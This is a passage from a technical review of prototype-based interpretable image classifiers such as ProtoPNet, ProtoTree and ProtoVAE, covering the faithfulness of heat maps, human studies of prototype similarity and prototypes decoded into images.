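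A square box around 10% of the pixels is about 71 pixels wide. Moving it sideways by 10 pixels gives a location change of about 25%. A score that falls from 4 to 3 gives an activation change of 25%. A prototype that falls behind five prototypes of other species has a rank change of 5.

These are the results with a ResNet-34 backbone:

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy on original photographs | Accuracy on altered photographs |
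|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

All four models depend on pixels outside the box to some extent. ProtoPool's box moves the most, ProtoPNet's score falls the most, and ProtoTree loses the most accuracy. TesNet does best on all three metrics. Sacha and colleagues retrained TesNet without the loss terms that make it distinctive, and the results hardly changed. They suspect that the reason is its similarity function, which uses a dot product instead of ProtoPNet's logarithm of a distance. Because the logarithm is very sensitive near a close match, differences between models in activation change may partly reflect how they calculate similarity rather than which pixels they depend on.

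The size of the receptive field also seems to matter. When Sacha and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a VGG-16 backbone, which has a narrower receptive field, the location change fell to 17.9% and the activation change to 7.0%. Accuracy on the original photographs was also lower, at 71.0%.

This is a worst-case test because the procedure searches for the most damaging changes, which an ordinary change of scenery would be unlikely to reproduce. The benchmark also cannot distinguish a badly drawn box from a match that depends on distant pixels. If the box is around a twig but the match depends on the bird's head, the procedure can alter the head because it lies outside the box. The score would then fall even though the match depends on a single compact part.

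### Training with hidden regions

Sacha and colleagues also propose two changes to training that make matches depend less on distant pixels. The simpler one, masking augmentation, alters half of the training images. In each of these, it fills one to six rectangles with grey or random noise, or adds noise to the existing pixels. This makes a prototype unreliable if it needs evidence from all over the image.

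The other change passes each image through the network twice. The first pass produces the activation map of a randomly chosen prototype of the correct class. The second pass uses a copy in which only the most highly activated region is visible. An alignment loss then penalises the difference between the two maps:

$$L_{\mathrm{align}} = \lVert s - \bar{s} \rVert_2$$

Here s is the map for the full image and s̄ is the map for the masked copy. If the masked pixels had no influence, the maps would be identical and the loss would be zero.

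With both changes, ProtoPNet's location change fell from 24.0% to 8.5% and its activation change from 23.7% to 1.7%. For TesNet, masking alone worked best and reduced the location change from 16.0% to 9.0%. ProtoTree improved less, from 27.7% to 20.7%, and ProtoPool barely improved, from 31.8% to 30.0%. ProtoPool's focal similarity already favours narrow peaks, which may leave less for the new training to improve.

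Each of these best versions was at least as accurate on the original photographs as the same model with ordinary training. ProtoPNet reached 76.5%, compared with 76.4%, and TesNet reached 82.6%, compared with 81.6%. Masking alone raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 78.6%, but adding the strongest alignment loss lowered it by about two points. The same setting reduced ProtoTree's accuracy to 72.4%, ten points below normal. The second pass also makes training take about 40% longer.

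### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Other methods keep the trained network unchanged and replace the enlarged map. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), which works backwards from the similarity score to the pixels. PRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that distributes a network's output over its inputs.

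PRP first assigns the whole similarity score to the cell with the best match. It then divides the score among the numbers in that cell's latent patch, giving more to those closest to the prototype's. If a patch had only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.03 from the prototype's, they would receive 75% and 25% of the score. PRP then passes the score back layer by layer, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Gautam and colleagues count only positive contributions, so inputs that contributed 3, 1 and −2 receive 75%, 25% and nothing. The resulting map can show separate areas of fine detail, but it leaves out evidence that lowered the score.

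One example is a photograph of a horse with a watermark in the grass at the bottom. The enlarged map highlights the lower left corner, which contains both grass and text. The PRP map highlights the text, which shows a confound that the enlarged map leaves ambiguous.

Gautam and colleagues then created a confound by adding a yellow square to every stop sign in a set of training photographs. A ProtoPNet trained on these photographs recognised all stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it. The enlarged maps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes had learned the square. Removing those two reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%. Refitting the last layer then raised it to 88.8%, compared with 38.2% on signs without the square, so the other eight prototypes evidently carried information about the square too.

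In a second network, trained with the square on only half of the stop signs, PRP marked the square for all ten prototypes, though faintly for three. In the enlarged maps, two prototypes again looked suspect, and removing them left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%.

SmoothGrads, an older, general method for explaining neural networks, uses gradients instead. A gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Because single gradients are noisy, SmoothGrads averages them over several copies of the image with random noise added. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies and multiplied the average by the pixel values.

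Wolf and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and divide a joint result among the players. Here the players are the pixels, and the result is the squared distance between the prototype and the best-matching latent patch:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

P is the set of all pixels, and S is a set of visible pixels. A fixed value replaces the rest. The formula gives the average change in the distance f when pixel i becomes visible, taken over all the orders in which the pixels could appear.

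Suppose a photograph has only two regions, a head and some foliage. The distance to the prototype is 1.0 with both hidden, 0.4 with only the head visible, 0.9 with only the foliage visible and 0.1 with both visible. Revealing the head reduces the distance by 0.6 if it is revealed first and by 0.8 if it is revealed second, for an average of 0.7. Revealing the foliage reduces it by 0.1 if first and by 0.3 if second, for an average of 0.2. The two averages add up to 0.9, the full reduction from 1.0 to 0.1.

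This property is called completeness. Shapley values also give credit to every pixel that has an effect, and only to those pixels. The enlarged map breaks all three rules. Its values do not add up to the distance, it can highlight pixels that had no effect, and cutting it off at the top 5% hides some that did. Calculating Shapley values exactly would require testing every possible set of visible pixels, so ProtoPFaith, Wolf and colleagues' method, uses an approximation that needs far fewer passes through the network. The method also requires dropping ProtoPNet's logarithm, so it explains a slightly modified network.

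Wolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map by removing the highest-ranked pixels from each prototype's source photograph and measuring how much the distance rose. On birds, dogs and chest X-rays, removing the pixels ProtoPFaith ranked highest had more than 1,000 times as much effect as removing those the enlarged map ranked highest. On the X-rays, the enlarged maps placed almost all of the pneumonia prototypes in the background, but according to ProtoPFaith, these prototypes depended on parts of the lungs and on general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

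The ProtoPFaith maps of birds included the head and body but also large areas of background. They suggest that the prototypes depend on most of the photograph, which makes the explanation harder to read because there may be no single part that matched.

### When the picture wrongs the model

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the enlarged map with PRP and SmoothGrads in a deletion test. They blackened up to 2% of an image's pixels, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured what fraction of the similarity score remained. The table gives the average of this fraction over the whole range of deletions for patches in test images. A lower number means that the pixels the method ranked highest mattered more to the score.

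| Model and backbone | Dataset | Enlarged map | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | CUB, cropped | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | CUB, cropped | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Stanford Cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | CUB, full | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Stanford Cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

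The enlarged map did worst of the three methods in every row, and for ProtoTree on birds it was barely better than a random map. The differences are small on cropped photographs, probably because the bird fills so much of the frame that even an inaccurate box is likely to land on it. They are also far smaller than the thousandfold difference that Wolf and colleagues found, but one test measures a distance, which can grow without limit, and the other measures a similarity score, which can fall by at most 100%.

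An inaccurate picture can hide a confound, as with the stop signs, or make a sound model look biased. CUB includes an outline of every bird, so Xu-Darme and colleagues counted the prototypes whose highlighted region had less than 5% of its area on the bird. For ProtoTree, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images fell below this threshold with the enlarged maps. With PRP, only 0.5% of each did, so most of the apparent background prototypes were artefacts of the drawing method.

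The figure of 0.5% is less certain. SmoothGrads still placed 8.7% of the prototypes and 14.5% of the test patches on the background, though it did worse than PRP in the deletion test. The 5% threshold is also lenient, because a region that is nine-tenths foliage counts as showing the bird. The choice of method mattered less for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs. With VGG-19, 15.4% of its prototypes seemed to show background on the enlarged maps and 10.0% still did with PRP, so some of them may really show background.

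These results cast doubt on earlier examples that rely on enlarged maps. In one of Nauta and colleagues' trees, for example, a green leaf appeared to separate a grey catbird from a black tern. The leaf may have been a real confound, or the match may have depended on the bird beside it. Newer work has begun to move away from these maps, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* uses PRP to draw its prototypes.

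### Limiting what a match can depend on

A backbone with smaller receptive fields can make a diffuse match compact, which a better map cannot do. Pixels outside a cell's receptive field have no effect on that cell, so smaller fields confine the match to a smaller region. *This actually looks like that* therefore uses BagNet, a backbone with small receptive fields of a fixed size.

Carmichael and colleagues built PixPNet from standard backbones cut off at an earlier layer. They calculated the exact receptive field of every cell and used these fields to draw the heat map, giving each pixel the highest similarity score of any cell it can affect. They looked for receptive fields small enough to show a part but large enough for accurate classification.

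The table gives results on full CUB photographs. The last two columns list the share of pixels needed to recover the original similarity score in a test that starts with random pixels and restores the photograph's pixels in the order a map ranks them.

| Backbone and last layer used | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels needed, PixPNet map | Pixels needed, enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
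| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% of image | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 78.1% | 29.5% | 99.2% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100% | 81.8% | – | – |

A receptive field of 9.7% is roughly 70 by 70 pixels, about the size of a bird's head in many photographs. Limiting the network to such fields lowers accuracy by 6.5 points compared with the ResNeXt version. Carmichael and colleagues count that version among the networks that locate object parts, but its receptive field covers the whole image, so it does not guarantee this. Even the smallest version listed here comes close to the 75.7% accuracy of the best single ProtoPNet that Chen and colleagues trained on full photographs.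 But PixPNet also measures similarity by angle, which may account for some of its accuracy. ProtoPNet's result may be too high, because Carmichael and colleagues found that its code let accuracy on the test images influence training.

*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) limits the input instead of the backbone. It uses a segmentation model to divide a photograph into objects and parts, then crops a rectangle around each segment. The backbone processes each crop separately and produces one vector for it, so a match cannot depend on anything outside its crop. With the segmentation model SAM2, ProtoMask reached 73.0% on CUB. A ProtoPNet with the same backbone reached 63.5% on full photographs and 68.6% on cropped ones. The training setup was not optimised for either model.

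The crops' usefulness depends on the segments. Accuracy fell to 60.1% with a different segmentation model. Neither segmentation model reliably divided birds of the same species into the same parts, and many prototypes represented most of the bird. ProtoMask scored 6% on a measure of how consistently a prototype stays on one body part, compared with 47% for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs.

Meinert and colleagues also show a PRP map of a ProtoPNet prototype that spreads across the photograph, and they say it is unclear whether PRP is imprecise or the prototype learned something diffuse. Changing pixels can help to distinguish the two. If removing the marked pixels barely affects the score, the map is wrong. If changes all over the photograph affect the score, the match is diffuse, and only a restricted or retrained network will give a compact one. Even with a faithful map and a small receptive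 field, the match may not be a good reason for the decision, because a yellow square on a stop sign fits inside a field of 70 by 70 pixels.

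## Similarity to the network and similarity to people

Even an accurate map of a match may not explain why the two patches matched. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) show a ProtoPNet prototype from a spotted catbird that matched a patch of another species in a different colour. A person would probably look for another green patch. When Nauta and colleagues altered the images, they found that the score depended on texture, contrast and shape. The dotted pattern had produced the match, and the colour hardly mattered.

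### Why close patches can look different

Training rewards prototypes for separating classes, whether or not they look like the image regions they match. As Davoodi and colleagues point out, a prediction is correct as long as the image is closer to the right class's prototype than to all the others. If the image is at distance 5 from the right prototype and 9 from the nearest other, the prediction is correct, even though a distance of 5 may be too large for any visible resemblance. Davoodi and colleagues found this in a TesNet with one prototype for each of seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. It reached about 88% accuracy, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

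The same problem appears in very simple images. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) rendered scenes of 3D shapes in which each of three classes had two shapes unique to it. They expected ProtoPNet to learn one prototype per shape. Instead, both prototypes of each class represented the same shape, since one shape was enough to identify the class. A ProtoTree trained on these scenes matched the edges of a cube to a sphere.

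A distance also doesn't show why a patch matches a prototype. Suppose a latent patch had only three numbers, for hue, shape and texture. A patch that differed from the prototype by 0.1 in hue alone would have a squared distance of 0.01, and so would one that differed by 0.1 in texture alone. Real latent patches are harder to interpret because their numbers have no such labels. Elhadri and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour, shape or neither, and they call cosine similarity unreliable too.

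People and networks may also weigh these properties differently. Nauta and colleagues cite research in which people judged similarity largely by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet relied strongly on texture. But other studies they cite found that networks were biased towards shape or colour.

### How people judge the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared the networks' similarity scores with people's ratings. Each study recruited 50 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched in a bird photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

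The evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker. Its scores are not comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, which was −0.25 in one study (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in another (p = 0.12), neither significant. They describe the lack of a significant negative correlation as a gap between people and the model, so a negative value apparently means agreement, perhaps because rank 1 is the best match. The p-values match a sample of ten points, for which a correlation must reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant. The −0.52 could therefore be moderate agreement that the sample was too small to confirm.

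Davoodi and colleagues object to fine-grained rating scales because people may disagree about what each option means. They also criticise HIVE for using the default rectangles from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which are too broad, and for testing only two part-prototype models on one dataset.

Their own study covered six such models on birds, cars and the seven animal groups. It also included ACE, a method that finds recurring image fragments without classifying anything. Each question showed two pairs of images from different methods. A pair consisted of a prototype and the region it matched or, for ACE, two fragments of the same concept. Workers chose the pair whose marked regions were conceptually closer, or answered "Both" or "None". The researchers outlined the area with activation above 70% instead of drawing a box. They admitted only workers who made no mistakes on a qualification test,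 and excluded those who failed check questions hidden among the real questions.

A separate test showed prototypes on their own. Workers decided whether the marked region was a relevant, identifying part of the subject.

| Method | Prototypes that people accepted | Matches that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| SPARROW (a ProtoPNet variant) | 51.8% | 36.7% |
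| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes as clear parts but accepted fewer than half of its matches, and no other model did better on matches. A part can be easy to recognise even if nobody knows which of its features the prototype's vector encodes. For example, someone may see a wing when the score depends on the wing's stripes.

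Adding the options "Both" and "None" made a large difference. When workers had to pick one of the two pairs, they chose TesNet's 72% of the time, which would have made its matches look good. Even with the added options, their answers depended partly on the other pair shown. Workers accepted 31% of TesNet's matches shown beside SPARROW's and 53% of those shown beside ProtoTree's. Some of this difference may be chance, since each pair of methods had only about 94 questions on average. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that workers rejected most matches from every model.

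Sinhamahapatra and colleagues asked 15 people about prototypes from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The participants judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's to be fully useful for identifying the class. Yet they guessed the class correctly 98% of the time from ProtoPNet's prototypes, compared with 55% for ProtoTree's, so a set of prototypes can apparently identify a class even if few of them are fully useful. The questions put ProtoTree at a disadvantage, because many prototypes along a path do not belong to the final class. The study was also small and measured usefulness, not whether prototypes resembled their matches. The researchers' own inspection gives more direct evidence on resemblance, as they found a prototype for a snowmobile's skis that matched wheels, tracks and even whole vehicles in a ProtoPNet with 97% accuracy.

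People made all these judgements from pictures, so some of the measured gap may come from how the software draws them. For one merganser prototype, the usual map highlighted the back of the head, while PRP highlighted the beak. A person who rejects such a match may be comparing the wrong regions. Davoodi and colleagues' outlines leave out the extra area a rectangle would include, but they still depend on the activation map. No study has yet separated drawing errors from real differences between people's similarity judgements and networks' similarity scores.

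Newer work has not settled the matter. Borycki and colleagues still had people compare ProDG's generated prototypes with input images on a scale from 1 to 5. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) instead uses LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures that approximate human perception of similarity. On these measures, its prototypes were on average 17% closer to the input images than those of ProtoPFormer, the best competitor. The paper acknowledges that the measures are imperfect and that human judgements would be ideal.

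### Altering one property at a time

Nauta and colleagues leave the trained network alone and test what each match depends on. They make five altered versions of a photograph. Three have a different hue, lower saturation or lower contrast. In the fourth, a wave-like distortion bends the shapes, and in the fifth, a noise filter smooths away fine texture. The importance of a property is the drop in the similarity score at the same patch:

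$$\phi_{\text{local}} = g - \hat g$$

Here g is the score for the original photograph and ĝ is the score for the altered one. If changing the hue lowers the score from 4 to 2.5, hue has an importance of 1.5 for that match.

They describe a prototype in general by averaging these drops over the training photographs, weighted by the original scores. Without the weights, photographs that lack the part would make every property look unimportant. Suppose the prototype scores 0.5 in a second photograph, both before and after the change of hue. The plain average of the two drops is 0.75, but the weighted average is (4 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0)/4.5, or about 1.33.

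The results can correct a natural misreading of a prototype. Hue had the most influence on one prototype that showed webbed feet, although the image suggests that shape matters. The best matches from other species had red feet, which confirmed the influence of hue. Hue mattered little for another prototype that seemed to represent a red eye, and its best matches had light and dark stripes around the eye. Prototypes that look alike can also differ. Of four similar prototypes for a white pelican, one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

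The method does not fully separate the properties, because smoothing the texture can also change a shape slightly. Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each alteration so that all five moved the training images equally far in latent space on average. This makes the importances easier to compare for one prototype, but it hides whether the network as a whole is more sensitive to hue or to texture. They also cite very small p-values as evidence that importances from training and test photographs do not differ, although small p-values normally indicate a difference.

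### Several patches for one prototype

Knowing that texture matters still leaves open which texture. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, therefore illustrate each prototype with several training patches. Their method, ProtoConcepts, turns a prototype from a point in latent space into a ball, and every patch inside the ball gets the same score. In the version for ProtoPNet, the score is

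$$\min\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right)$$

where d is the distance from the ball's centre to the nearest patch of the image and r sets the size of the ball. With r at 0.1, patches at squared distances of 0.02 and 0.08 both score 2.40, and a patch at 0.5 scores 1.10. Any training patch inside the ball is therefore an equally valid illustration, and the method needs no projection.

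In a ProtoPool with 202 prototypes and a starting radius of 4.0, only 61 balls contained any training patches. Removing the empty balls lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%, even after further training. With a starting radius of 5.0, every ball contained at least one training patch and accuracy was 85.0%, but larger balls may mix patches that have little in common.

For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch shows a red throat, which a birdwatcher would also look for. The several patches from ProtoConcepts suggest a broader pattern of a grey head above a white breast, with a red or grey throat.

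Ma and colleagues tested whether the extra patches help people work out the model's prediction. Participants saw explanations for the model's two most probable classes and picked the class they thought it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, which was no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues had about 50 participants per method but used only ten photographs, and they did not ask participants what the patches had in common. Extra patches also cannot separate features that always occur together. If every patch shows a grey head and a white breast, the viewer cannot tell whether the match depends on both.

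### A separate channel for colour

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape and texture within the network. One branch processes a greyscale image, so it can use shape and texture but not hue. The other receives a coarse grid of colours and processes each cell separately. LucidPPN multiplies the two branches' scores at every location. A head with a shape and texture score of 0.9 and a colour score of 0.2 gets 0.18, and the explanation can show that the mismatch was in colour. Training also aligns the prototypes of all classes with the same list of parts, so a user can compare the heads of two species directly.

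Adding the colour branch raised accuracy on the CUB bird photographs from 80.4% to 81.8% but left it at 91.7% on Stanford Cars, where cars of the same model come in many colours. When Pach and colleagues changed the hues of the bird photographs while preserving their brightness, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. PIP-Net therefore relied heavily on colour, which cannot be seen from its usual display of ten patches.

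In a study with 30 workers per method, workers identified the model's prediction from two options 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net. The difference was barely significant (one-sided p = 0.044). LucidPPN was 2.8 points less accurate than PIP-Net on CUB, and it cannot separate shape from texture.

### Groups of similar parts

*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced PCMNet, which compares larger regions. It learns to divide each image into a few parts, such as wheels or wings, and computes one vector per part. It then clusters each part's vectors within every class. The centre of each cluster is a concept, and the network describes a new image by how similar the image's parts are to these centres. In one example, Alehdaghi and colleagues interpret the concepts for a Dodge Durango as "lofty fenders", a "shiny metal grille" and square lights.

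These phrases are the researchers' interpretation of the highlighted regions, since PCMNet learns no words. They evaluated the model with automatic metrics. On CUB, removing the most important concept lowered accuracy by 55 points, compared with 9 for ProtoPNet and 5 for PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt backbone. This shows that the most important concept strongly affects the decision, but not that people would see its members as alike. PCMNet also feeds features from outside its learned parts directly into the class scores, so the concepts do not account for the whole decision.

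### Whether people have to recognise the match

On one view, an explanation fails if people cannot recognise it, because its purpose is to let them follow the decision. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues require every prototype to correspond to a distinct entity that is meaningful to people. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that prototypes learned without human concepts may capture recurring visual patterns instead. For example, a user who takes the webbed-feet prototype to mean webbing will expect high scores for the wrong birds.

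On the other view, a network may use real features that people do not notice or have no name for. Ma and colleagues give the example of breast tissue in a mammogram that is hard to describe and has no established term. Nauta and colleagues want to explain the model's perception, not human perception, and doubt that the two will ever fully coincide. Training a network to make only matches that people accept could remove a useful feature. Worse, the network could keep using the feature while showing people a more familiar picture, which would also hide a confound. People also do not all agree with one another. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) treats the consistency of a prototype in natural photographs as subjective and lets users split prototypes that seem to mix two concepts.

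The second view is right that a match need not be obvious at first sight, but someone must still be able to interpret it. A user who suspects that the webbed-foot prototype represents red can recolour the feet and see whether the score falls. If it does, and the same idea predicts the scores of new photographs, the user understands the match despite having misread the picture at first. If no such idea predicts the scores, the feature may still be real, but the pair of pictures does not show what it is.

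## Prototypes that can be decoded into images

A network can also show what a prototype stands for by generating an image from its vector instead of displaying a training photograph. Li, Liu and colleagues built such a network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), and three of them later worked on ProtoPNet.

### An autoencoder with prototypes

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder g, which is trained to rebuild the image from that vector. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, Li and colleagues compressed each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers and placed 15 prototypes in the same latent space. Each prototype represents a whole image and has the same form as an encoded one, so the decoder can turn it into an image.

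To classify a digit, the network computes the squared distance between the encoded image and every prototype. Each class score is a weighted sum of these 15 distances, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss has four terms:

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert g(f(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2, \quad R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i) \rVert^2, \quad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j \rVert^2$$

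E is the cross-entropy, and R is the error in rebuilding the n training images. R₁ pulls each of the m prototypes towards its nearest encoded training image, so that the prototypes decode into realistic images. R₂ pulls each encoded training image towards its nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data. ProtoPNet's cluster cost is a version of R₂ for patches and prototypes of the correct class, and its projection step replaces R₁.

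Li and colleagues tested the last two terms on computer-generated pictures of cars, which the network had to classify by viewing angle, with 11 angles in total. The decoded prototypes did not look like real images without R₁, and some of them looked very similar to each other without R₂. With both terms, the network reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 94.2% for a similar network without the decoder and prototypes.

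The prototype network classified the digits with 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. The decoded prototypes were sharp and mostly looked like real handwriting. Three of them showed a 6, each with a differently shaped loop.

The classifier's inputs are the image's distances from these prototypes, so the important weights are negative, and a class loses points when the image is far from its prototype. The prototype that looks like a 1 has a weight of −24.16 for that class. Class 1 loses about 48 points if the image is at a squared distance of 2 from this prototype, but only 2.4 if the distance is 0.1. A 6 wins mainly because the other digits lose more, so showing only the nearest prototype leaves out most of the calculation. The nearest prototype may also belong to a different class from the predicted one. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness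 of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) changed images slightly so that a wrong digit's prototype became the nearest while the predicted label stayed the same.

A prototype's appearance can also be misleading about its role. One that looks like a 2 has a weight of −2.69 for class 2 but larger negative weights for class 7 (−4.82) and class 8 (−4.14). Li and colleagues point out that it would look like a 7 without its tail and like an 8 if two of its ends were joined.

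### Why photographs come out blurred

The decoder's failure on natural photographs, which led Chen and colleagues to use projection instead, probably comes from the squared error in R. If several different images are plausible for the same vector, the decoder minimises its expected error by drawing their average. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) derives this for a simplified dataset with one image per class. Wherever the classes overlap in latent space, the best decoder draws a blend:

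$$g^*(z) = \sum_i r_i(z)\, a_i$$

Here aᵢ is the image for class i, and rᵢ(z) is the probability that a vector at z came from that class. If a vector has a 60% chance of being a 4 and a 40% chance of being a 9, a pixel that is white only in the 9 comes out 40% white.

Centred digits on a black background leave little room for such uncertainty, but photographs of one bird species differ in pose, lighting and background. Photographs also need far more compression. Reducing a digit image from 784 numbers to 40 makes it about 20 times smaller, while reducing a 224 by 224 colour photograph from 150,528 numbers to 512 would make it nearly 300 times smaller.

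When a decoded prototype is blurry, it is hard to tell why a detail is missing. Li and colleagues found that their prototypes for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, lacked stripes and collars, and concluded that the network had learned that outlines matter more than such details. That may be right, but a decoder that averages over many shirts would also lose the stripes, whether or not the classifier used them.

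### ProtoVAE

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a distribution of points instead of a single point. The encoder outputs the distribution's mean μ and spread σ, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a point drawn at random from it. This also trains the decoder on points near each encoded image. ProtoVAE compares the same random point with five or ten prototypes per class using ProtoPNet's similarity formula, and a linear layer turns the scores into a prediction.

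The loss adds cross-entropy, an orthogonality term and the following:

$$L_{\mathrm{VAE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j} \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_l s_{il}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(\phi_j, I)\big)\Big)$$

The inner sums cover only prototypes of the image's own class. The rebuilt image is x̂ᵢ, and sᵢⱼ is the image's similarity to prototype φⱼ. The divergence D_KL measures how much the image's encoded distribution differs from a unit-variance normal distribution centred on the prototype, and it includes half the squared distance between their centres. If an image has similarities of 3 and 1 to two prototypes, its divergence from the first gets 75% of the weight and its divergence from the second gets 25%. Minimising this term draws the encoded images towards the prototypes, which the decoder later has to turn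 into images.

The orthogonality term resembles TesNet's, except that it first subtracts the average of a class's prototypes from each of them. The resulting vectors can never be fully orthogonal. With two prototypes, for instance, they point in opposite directions. The term is lowest when all the prototypes of a class are equally far from one another, which still prevents them from collapsing onto one point.

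Removing the divergence term lowered accuracy on MNIST from 99.4% to 58.8% and spoiled the decoded images. Removing the orthogonality term as well brought accuracy back to 98.9%, so the damage apparently came from the orthogonality term spreading out the prototypes when nothing kept the images near them.

Gautam and colleagues compared ProtoVAE with an ordinary classifier and a ProtoPNet that used the same small encoders:

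| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | ProtoVAE | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5% | 91.9% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of animals and vehicles) | 83.9% | 84.6% | 67.8% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.7% | 87.5% | 58.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.3% | 92.2% | 88.6% |

ProtoVAE roughly matches the ordinary classifier, but its lead over ProtoPNet is doubtful. A later paper by members of the same group reports 84.9% for ProtoPNet on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than ProtoVAE's result. The 17-point gap in the table is therefore probably due more to that particular ProtoPNet than to the use of a decoder.

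The decoded prototypes look good for simple images. They include 2s with flat bottoms and 2s with rounded ones, and the SVHN prototypes show a single digit even though many of the photographs contain several. On CIFAR-10 the prototypes are blurry, and with only three per class it is hard to tell that the car prototypes show cars. Gautam and colleagues regard the blur as a sign that a prototype represents the average of a group of images, whereas a sharp training photograph represents only one.

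Their own experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Using more prototypes per class gave sharper pictures, as expected if each had to cover less variation. But giving reconstruction error more weight in training also sharpened them, and at a weight of 100, whiskers appeared on the sketched cats.

ProtoVAE can also handle larger images if they vary in limited ways. On 224 by 224 pixel portraits of celebrities, it distinguished men from women with 98.2% accuracy, and its prototypes had recognisable hairstyles and skin colours but blurred outlines. One prototype assigned to men lay among the encodings of women. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it helped to represent men with long hair.

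Decoded prototypes are still used for simpler data and other tasks. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adapts ProtoVAE to recognise inputs unlike its training data. It uses only the nearest prototype of each class, which makes the decision easier to follow. *Pro-t-VAE* (2026) is designed for noisy training images. Its prototypes for digits and clothes stayed recognisable under heavy noise, while those of competing models blurred or became copies of one another.

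### An invertible network

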